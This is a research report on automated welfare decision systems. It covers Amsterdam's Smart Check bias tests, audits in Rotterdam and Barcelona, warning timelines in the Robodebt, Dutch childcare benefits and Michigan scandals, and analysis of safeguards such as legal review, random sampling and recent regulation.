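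An older review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), points more clearly towards harm from overload. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users similarly said that when time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some also described staying busy with the AI without thinking about the content. An agency's logs could therefore show that an official opened and approved every file even if nobody had really checked any of them.

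The pressures in the scandals were also far greater than a laboratory is likely to create. At its height, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week. If a proper check took an hour, reviewing that many cases would have needed more than 500 full-time staff, and training would not have let a much smaller team do the work.

### Building Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

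The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its results. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, describes three stages of human review: one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate and a third would decide. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to trust the model too much.

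The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented people on benefits, advised the city to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, and continued the project.

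The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The labels also depended on subjective judgements, so the model could reproduce the investigators' prejudices as well as their skill.

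### The bias test and the correction

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

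Whether a model looks fair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

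A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but the other measures favoured Dutch applicants. This is possible because the two groups had different base rates, the p in the earlier formula. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the others deserved investigation. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot treat both groups equally on all four measures. The base rates may also reflect investigators' past suspicions.

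Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly. In training, it gave more weight to past cases of Western applicants with real problems and non-Western applicants without any, and less weight to the opposite cases. This removed nearly all the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. In internal tests, the corrected model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

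Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a related problem, that balancing the model by nationality could still leave it unfair to smaller groups such as migrant women.

### The live trial

In a 2023 trial, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, though accounts of the trial's dates and results differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

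The project page on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias as inconclusive. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the old process during the trial, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. Lighthouse also relied on totals calculated by the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier data.

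The trial was too small to show whether the difference between men and women reflected real discrimination or chance. If the model wrongly flagged 200 people, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 percent difference would mean about 110 women and 90 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six.

The excess of investigations is easier to explain. Lighthouse suggests that the city set the cutoff for a flag too low because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the cutoff could have fixed this. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between training data and real cases a distribution shift, and warn that it can make a model look much better in testing than in use.

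In November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. Its manager wanted to test for about another 12 months, but the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured bias among them and had not corrected it.

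### Why Amsterdam could stop

Amsterdam lost little by stopping. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, for a total of less than a quarter of one year's projected savings. Neither the city nor the journalists describe any budget that depended on those savings. The old process was ready to resume, and the city had its own analysts to measure what had gone wrong.

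The Dutch Benefits Service and the Australian officials behind Robodebt were in a harder position because their governments had already budgeted for the savings. The Australian officials also had warnings from their own tests, but nobody had to act on them. An agency that is counting on savings has a strong reason to go ahead despite a bad test result, so testing protects claimants only if a bad result can stop the launch.

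Politics also contributed to Amsterdam's decision to stop the pilot. Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot that showed "enormous bias". After the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch politician could expect more blame for discrimination than for lost savings. The desire to avoid blame therefore favoured stopping, whereas it had helped to keep Robodebt running. Amsterdam is only one case, and no published work classifies how financially distressed the city was when the project began.

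### Audits of working systems in Rotterdam and Barcelona

Rotterdam had used a welfare fraud model for years before outsiders examined it. The model, trained on 12,707 past investigations, scored about 30,000 people on benefits using 315 pieces of information about each, including caseworkers' impressions. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data and tested how it scored different groups. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the tests showed bias against women, parents, people whose first language was not Dutch and other vulnerable groups. The city, which has since stopped using the model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check for such bias. A basic test like Amsterdam's could have revealed the problem before launch.

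Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, relies more on people. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and draw up shortlists for employers. The 2026 audit *Applied and Filtered* covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. It followed candidates through seven stages, from the employer's job description to the final choice.

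The main measure was the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Overall, the agency looked fair to women, who made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired. More detailed comparisons showed gaps:

| Group compared | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
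|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Women and men aged 46–55 | 10.4% and 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.30 |

The last ratio is based on only 285 entries, of which about ten led to a shortlisting. The data included no one aged 55 or over, though this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

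The audit could not determine what caused the gaps. TalentClue's matching method was secret even from the agency, and analysts kept no record of their search terms or why they rejected people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. Because the same person could appear in many pairings, the tests of statistical significance probably overstate how certain the gaps are. But the audit shows that human involvement can make a system harder to check if nobody records what the people involved did.

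The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18 to 9 percent. An auditor looking at a single year would have missed these changes, just as Amsterdam's test on old applications failed to predict the live results.

### Do the results apply to agencies in distress?

Experiments with paid volunteers probably make human reviewers look worse than they are, because the participants have little reason to care about the answer. Trials with willing agencies probably have the opposite bias, because an agency that fears a scandal or depends on the savings is less likely to let researchers in. Grimon and Mills worked with an agency that had agreed to an evaluation. Amsterdam handed over its documents at once, while Lighthouse spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere.

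The technical findings should apply to almost any agency, whatever its finances. A model trained mostly on problem cases will tend to flag too many people, and an overall average can hide a gap between groups. Distress would probably make such faults harder to find, since Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that a shortage of technical staff makes a model in use difficult to monitor. The findings about behaviour are less certain to carry over, because careful review takes time and stopping a system requires a decision-maker who can bear the consequences.

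An agency with a backlog could cheaply fill the largest gap in this evidence by testing whether heavier caseloads make reviewers miss more errors. It could randomly assign some reviewers heavier caseloads than others and add closed cases with known correct answers, so that mistakes on them would not harm claimants. About 200 such cases in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, though the test would need somewhat more cases if only a few people reviewed them all. In the example of 650 flags, that fall would raise the false accusation rate from 23 to 38 percent.

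## Which safeguards would have caught the failures, and when

In all three main cases, people in government knew about a serious fault long before the harm stopped. The dates of their warnings help show which safeguards could have worked, and how early.

The months below are counted from each warning, or from the start of the harmful practice if that came later, until the practice ended. Australia stopped basing debts on averages alone in November 2019, the highest Dutch benefits court dropped the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and Michigan turned off computer-only fraud findings around August 2015. The figures are upper limits because an agency needs time to act on a warning.

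### Australia: five years of warnings

| Date | Warning | Who had it and could have acted | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2014 | Policy and legal advice that averaging did not fit the law | Social Services, and from January 2015 Human Services | 52 |
| May–June 2015 | Pilot in which about 60% of people did not respond | Senior managers at Human Services | 52 |
| Early 2016 | Objections from a compliance officer | Her managers at Human Services | About 45 |
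| 9 March 2016 | Slides showing that the scheme used averaging | Senior officials at Social Services | 44 |
| 6 January 2017 | Acting secretary's request for legal advice | Human Services | 34 |
| 8 March 2017 | First of five rulings by one tribunal member that averaging was unlawful | Both departments | 32 |
| April 2017 | End of the Ombudsman's investigation | The Ombudsman and both departments | 31 |
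| 2017 | Critical review by consultants | Human Services and its minister | At least 22 |
| August 2018 | Draft outside advice that averaging was impermissible | Social Services | 15 |

The later figures somewhat overstate the harm, because Human Services stopped applying averages to unanswered reviews between February and August 2017. The 381,000 people who later received refunds equal roughly 7,300 for each month of the scheme.

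After the 2015 pilot, officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary. An email of 25 November recorded Mark Withnell's advice that the brief would not go to her. According to the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the royal commission thought this may have been because Campbell had heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or may have been because her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

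Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process did not find all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the compliance help desk, and later her director. On 25 January 2017 she wrote directly to Campbell. That day Campbell falsely assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

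Social Services had dropped its objection in 2015 on the understanding that the scheme would not use averaging. At a meeting on 9 March 2016, a Human Services official presented Social Services staff with slides showing that it did. The royal commission found that Serena Wilson attended, and rejected her evidence that she had not known about the averaging until January 2017.

Human Services' acting secretary asked for legal advice on its use of averaging on 6 January 2017, eighteen months after the launch, and the department still had none at that point. The royal commission found that Campbell had officials stop work on the request because she was concerned the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The department's lawyers could produce only weak arguments for averaging, but Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, never advised the executives in writing to get an outside opinion.

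Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard disputes over benefits, had been questioning the debts since 2016. In 431 of 545 cases (79 percent), they were not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, according to The Canberra Times. They accepted the method in the other 114, but the royal commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled five times that the scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* dates the first ruling to 8 March 2017.

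Human Services did not appeal against these rulings or change its method. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat, the department could keep averaging everyone else's income without attracting attention. The theory of blame avoidance predicts this quiet settling of individual complaints.

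The manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than one a week. Staff had other work, but one or two people could have read the cases on averaging.

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017. The royal commission did not find enough evidence to infer that the government had let it lapse to prevent scrutiny. In 2018, Carney published a journal article on the scheme. The article and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In an August 2018 draft, the firm concluded that averaging was impermissible. The department never had the draft finalised, and the scheme continued until after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion in September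 2019.

### The 2017 Ombudsman inquiry and the consultants' report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017. At a meeting on 16 January, Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. Social Services then left the advice out of its answer to the Ombudsman's first request for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) counts this omission as part of Wilson's corrupt conduct.

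Social Services eventually handed over the 2014 advice, combined with new advice from 2017. The royal commission found that the accompanying explanation contained three false statements, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts:

- Human Services had changed how it planned to use averaging after Social Services objected in 2015.
- Because of that change, Social Services no longer thought the scheme needed legislation.
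- The 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 would have exposed the last of these statements, but the royal commission found that officials deliberately withheld those instructions. It also found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

This deception only partly explains why the investigation failed. The royal commission criticised Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, for leaving concerns about legality out of the April 2017 report and for neither obtaining nor recommending outside legal advice. The Canberra Times reported that, in the commission's view, the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". When the report came out, newspapers had already described how averaging worked and anyone could read the Social Security Act, so an outside lawyer could have answered the legal question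 without help from either department.

The minister, Alan Tudge, also commissioned the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme in 2017. PwC never delivered a final report, because Human Services told it that a presentation midway through the work was enough (The New Daily (2023)). Critical findings in a final report would have been harder for the minister and the Ombudsman to overlook, though the report might not have stopped the scheme, since PwC was hired to help with operational problems, not to assess legality.

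### The Netherlands and Michigan

| Date | Warning | Who had it and could have acted | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Head of the Dutch tax office on the effect of recoveries on parents | Ministry of Social Affairs | 76 |
| Late 2014 or early 2015 | Benefits Service's proposal to base the benefit on costs actually paid | Ministry of Social Affairs | About 58 |
| March 2017 | Internal legal memo on CAF 11 | Managers of the Benefits Service | 31 |
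| August 2017 | Dutch national ombudsman's report on CAF 11 | Tax office, ministers and parliament | 26 |
| April 2014 | Michigan hearing at which the agency conceded there was no fraud | Michigan's unemployment agency | 16 |
| May 2014 | Contractor's report that source documents were missing | Michigan's unemployment agency | 15 |
| 2016 | State audits in Michigan | Legislators and the agency | 0 |

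The 2017 memo came from Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the Benefits Service and later the junior minister responsible for redress. She advised that the service had acted wrongly in the CAF 11 operation and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not receive the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation but could not order it.

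Both 2017 warnings concerned a single operation, so acting on them would have helped a few hundred families first. Ending the all-or-nothing rule for everyone was harder, because the ministry and the highest benefits court both supported the rule. The earlier proposal to base the benefit on costs actually paid could have prevented more harm, because it addressed the rule itself.

Michigan's agency treated the errors revealed by appeals as individual mistakes. It conceded in April 2014 that Robert Kester had not committed fraud, but left the software running. Its policy lawyer, Stephen Geskey, had advised against the automatic fraud rules. If he did so before the launch, following his advice would have prevented all 22 months of their use.

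The agency made 53,633 fraud findings in those months, about 2,400 a month. It later reversed about 70 percent of those that people had not appealed. At that rate, each month of delay produced roughly 1,700 false accusations. The state auditor general's 2016 audits came after the agency had turned off the automated findings, so they could only speed up refunds and repairs.

### Legal advice before approval

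Legal advice before approval could have caught the failure earliest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if officials had obtained competent independent advice, ministers would "very likely" not have approved Robodebt without a change in the law, if at all. The evidence for this is strong, because a Social Services lawyer identified the problem in one sentence in 2014, and the outside lawyers who examined averaging in 2018 and 2019 found the same fault.

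But lawyers can assess only the scheme officials describe to them. A lawyer who read only the March 2015 budget proposal, which left out averaging, might have approved Robodebt. The lawyer would also need to see worked examples of the calculation, including one for a person who had a job for half the year, because a division by 26 is much harder to hide in a worked example than in a general description.

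An agency can also weaken the safeguard of legal advice by relying on its own lawyers. The royal commission found that the in-house legal teams at both departments were "compromised". In September 2017, the Social Services team sought advice to justify averaging (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). To avoid this, the National Anti-Corruption Commission suggested that each such budget proposal include a formal opinion from an independent lawyer that the measure is lawful. A rushed timetable would then have less effect, since a proposal could not go to Cabinet without the opinion.

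The royal commission's recommendations are less strict. They require a proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, agrees with it. A department that has avoided asking for advice, as Human Services had in 2015, has nothing to include. The National Anti-Corruption Commission nevertheless considered these recommendations sufficient.

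In Michigan, early legal advice could have prevented the automated fraud findings, because state law already required the agency to appoint representatives to determine the facts of a claim. In the Netherlands, such advice might have kept nationality out of the risk model, but it would have done little about the all-or-nothing rule, which the highest court accepted at the time.

### Written assumptions and pilots that can stop a launch

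The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document the assumptions behind expected savings and the source of each figure, and give this documentation to the Department of Finance. A finance official might have exposed the weakness in Robodebt's forecast by asking for evidence that every discrepancy was a probable debt. The department could not have reached the expected savings without averaging income, so the forecast was also a clue to the method.

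The Dutch experience suggests that documentation has a limited effect. In 2013 the tax office wrote down its assumptions, including those that were guesses, and the measures went ahead. A distressed agency can meet all its documentation requirements and still choose favourable figures, so someone outside the agency should choose the pessimistic figures to test.

A pilot gives better evidence than a forecast, but the evidence is useful only if the agency has time to act on it. Human Services ran its pilot in May and June 2015 and started the scheme on 1 July, the date promised in its budget proposal. The Dutch Benefits Service launched its risk model within two weeks of approving a pilot. Both agencies left too little time for the results to change their plans.

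A stopping rule sets in advance what result will prevent or delay a launch. Robodebt could have had a rule against raising any debts if more than, say, 30 percent of people failed to respond. The actual figure was 60 percent, so the rule would have stopped the scheme before it started.

Amsterdam did not depend on the savings, but an agency that does will be tempted to relax such a rule or dismiss a bad result as an early, temporary problem. The people running the pilot should therefore send the results directly to an auditor or another body that can enforce the rule.

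### Re-examining a random sample

Once a system is running, an agency can check it by fully re-examining a few randomly chosen decisions. Suppose that each month an outside team re-examines 20 decisions against the claimant and pauses the system if four or more are wrong. Let q be the share of all such decisions that are wrong. The chance of finding exactly k errors in the sample is

C(20, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

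where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 20. The chance of a pause is 1 minus the sum of these probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns assume that the team draws a fresh sample each month.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Paused by one sample | Paused within 3 months | Paused within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 13% | 35% | 82% |
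| 25% | 77% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 93% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Twenty cases are enough to catch a very bad system, though far too few to measure an error rate precisely. The test would miss a system with a 25 percent error rate about one month in four, but would very probably catch it within three months. A fairly good system, with 5 percent of its decisions wrong, would have an 18 percent chance of being paused unnecessarily during a year. The team could keep such a pause short by checking another 100 cases before deciding what to do.

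Michigan eventually reversed 85 percent of the unappealed fraud findings its computer made, so the first sample would almost certainly have stopped the system. If the agency had drawn the sample in the first month and taken two months to examine it, automated findings would have ended in January 2014, about 19 months sooner than they did. On the same assumptions, Robodebt would have stopped at the end of September 2015, about 49 months sooner. Robodebt's error rate is unknown, but even if only a third of its debts were wrong, one sample would have had a 94 percent chance of triggering a pause.

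These results depend on what the reviewers do. Michigan's staff reached many of the same wrong answers as the computer because they applied the same rules. If Human Services had asked its officers to repeat the averaging, they would only have confirmed that the software had divided correctly. A proper review has to establish what the person earned each fortnight. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that Human Services had the power to request or compel records such as payslips and bank statements. If the evidence does not prove a debt, reviewers should count the decision as wrong.

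The outside team also needs to draw the sample itself from a complete list of decisions. If the agency chose the cases, it could leave out people who never replied, who were the most likely to receive debts calculated from averaged income.

Sampling would have been much less useful in the Dutch case. Reviewers applying the all-or-nothing rule would have confirmed even the ruinous debts. To reveal the problem, they would also have had to record each debt's size relative to the parent's actual shortfall.

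### Reversed decisions, staff warnings and outside audits

Appeals take longer to reveal a fault, because people first have to receive a decision, contest it and wait for a hearing. Tribunal members were rejecting Robodebt debts in 2016, so a system for tracking their rulings could have stopped the scheme at least 34 months before it ended. Tracking only the overall reversal rate would probably not have been enough, because the 545 rulings on averaging were only about 1 percent of the tribunal's decisions over four years, assuming 13,000 a year. The department would have had to sort the rulings by reason.

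The royal commission recommended that both departments identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions on significant points of law or policy. Publication matters more when an agency is in political distress, because journalists and other claimants can then read rulings that the agency might ignore. An agency can still avoid an unwelcome ruling by conceding a case before the hearing, so any count of reversals should include concessions.

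Tracking reversals would have revealed less in the Netherlands, where the highest court upheld the strict rule, and in Michigan, where many accused people never appealed.

Front-line staff often notice a fault before anyone appeals. Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, has sued the Australian government in the Federal Court over how her managers treated her (Neilson 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Blake says that around the middle of 2016 she objected to averaging the income of people whose casual earnings varied each fortnight. Her team leader allegedly told her to continue, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. She also alleges that her managers checked more of her work after she testified to the royal commission in January 2023. These are allegations in her court claim rather than findings.

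Legal protection might encourage people like Blake to speak up, but it does not make anyone act on what they say. Taylor's complaint reached the head of the department but changed nothing, and Palmen's managers did not follow her written advice. Staff therefore need to be able to report a suspected legal fault to someone outside the agency who can obtain the documents and consult an independent lawyer.

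The royal commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it. None of its 57 recommendations specifically strengthens legal protection for whistleblowers. A distressed agency can easily disable an internal feedback process, since the managers who receive the complaints may be the people who promised the savings.

Outside audits usually came too late in these cases. The Australian and Dutch ombudsmen reported in 2017, and Michigan's auditor general in 2016. Regular audits from the start could have caught the failures sooner, particularly if auditors had drawn the random samples described above. But auditors depend on the agency for records, and during Robodebt, officials misled an investigator and stopped a consultant from finishing a report.

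To make this harder, the royal commission recommended a legal duty on agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman, a further power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a log of communications during an investigation. It also recommended that each agency's legal division oversee the agency's responses, which seems a weak safeguard given what the commission found about the departments' own lawyers.

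### What governments had enacted by December 2026

In February 2026, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented the recommendations on including legal advice with budget proposals, documenting savings assumptions and responding to the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. This is the government's account of its own progress. The department did not say how well the new rules work or mention the recommendation to give the Department of Finance the documents behind a savings forecast.

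Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The royal commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider one, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on reform from November 2024 to January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). In July 2026 the government listed a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decisions among its priorities, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026).

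Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override high-risk systems and give claimants a fast right to review. Chaney argues that the bill is needed now because, for most of a year, an algorithm determined funding for older people's care and staff could not correct it. OPAX's page tracking the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no stage after 7 September, when the bill was introduced and its second reading began.

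Two narrower changes would have done little to stop Robodebt. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. But the note is for officials preparing new laws, and Robodebt's designers insisted that they did not need a new law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make using personal information. Human Services could have met that requirement without revealing that its calculation was unlawful.

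The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, but agencies have largely been free to decide what to list. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government, of which only about 5 percent were in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. The Dutch government also promotes a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, but Smart Check showed that such an assessment does not replace a test on real applications.

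Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires impact assessments for many federal systems that make or support decisions about people. Departments fill in a questionnaire, publish the results and apply stronger safeguards to systems with a greater impact. They had published only a few dozen assessments when the federal AI register opened in late 2025 with about 400 systems. That does not prove that departments broke the rules, because many of those systems do not make decisions about people and do not need an assessment. But departments assess their own systems, and one that is short of staff may overlook the same risks in the questionnaire that it overlooks in practice.

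The European Union's AI Act will impose stricter duties on high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight, and public bodies will have to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in July.

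The EU AI Act would probably cover a model trained on past cases, such as the Dutch one. But its definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt or MiDAS might be exempt from the high-risk duties. The Act also would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule for Dutch parents.

### Do safeguards protect people who owe money?

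Agencies can object that these checks, such as getting legal advice or running a pilot, delay the recovery of real overpayments, which can be large. A pause triggered by four errors in 20 cases would also suspend the 16 correct decisions.

A short delay usually does little harm when a debt is old. Robodebt pursued payments up to five years old, and a 2016 law had removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so a few months of checking would not have cancelled any valid debt. The monthly sample would also take little work. At its peak the scheme sent about 87,000 letters a month, more than 4,000 for each case in the sample.

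Robodebt cost more than twice what it saved, so skipping the checks was far more expensive than doing them. If parliament had refused to change the law, the government would have permanently lost the expected savings, but it had no legal right to debts based only on averaged income.

The objection is stronger when an agency is about to pay a new claim. Michigan paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, and money like that is hard to recover. An agency facing a wave of false claims may reasonably use a lightly tested risk score to choose which new claims staff should check first. It should limit how long it can hold a payment, because an honest claimant may need the money for rent. The agency has much less reason to hurry when it uses software to declare a debt from several years ago.
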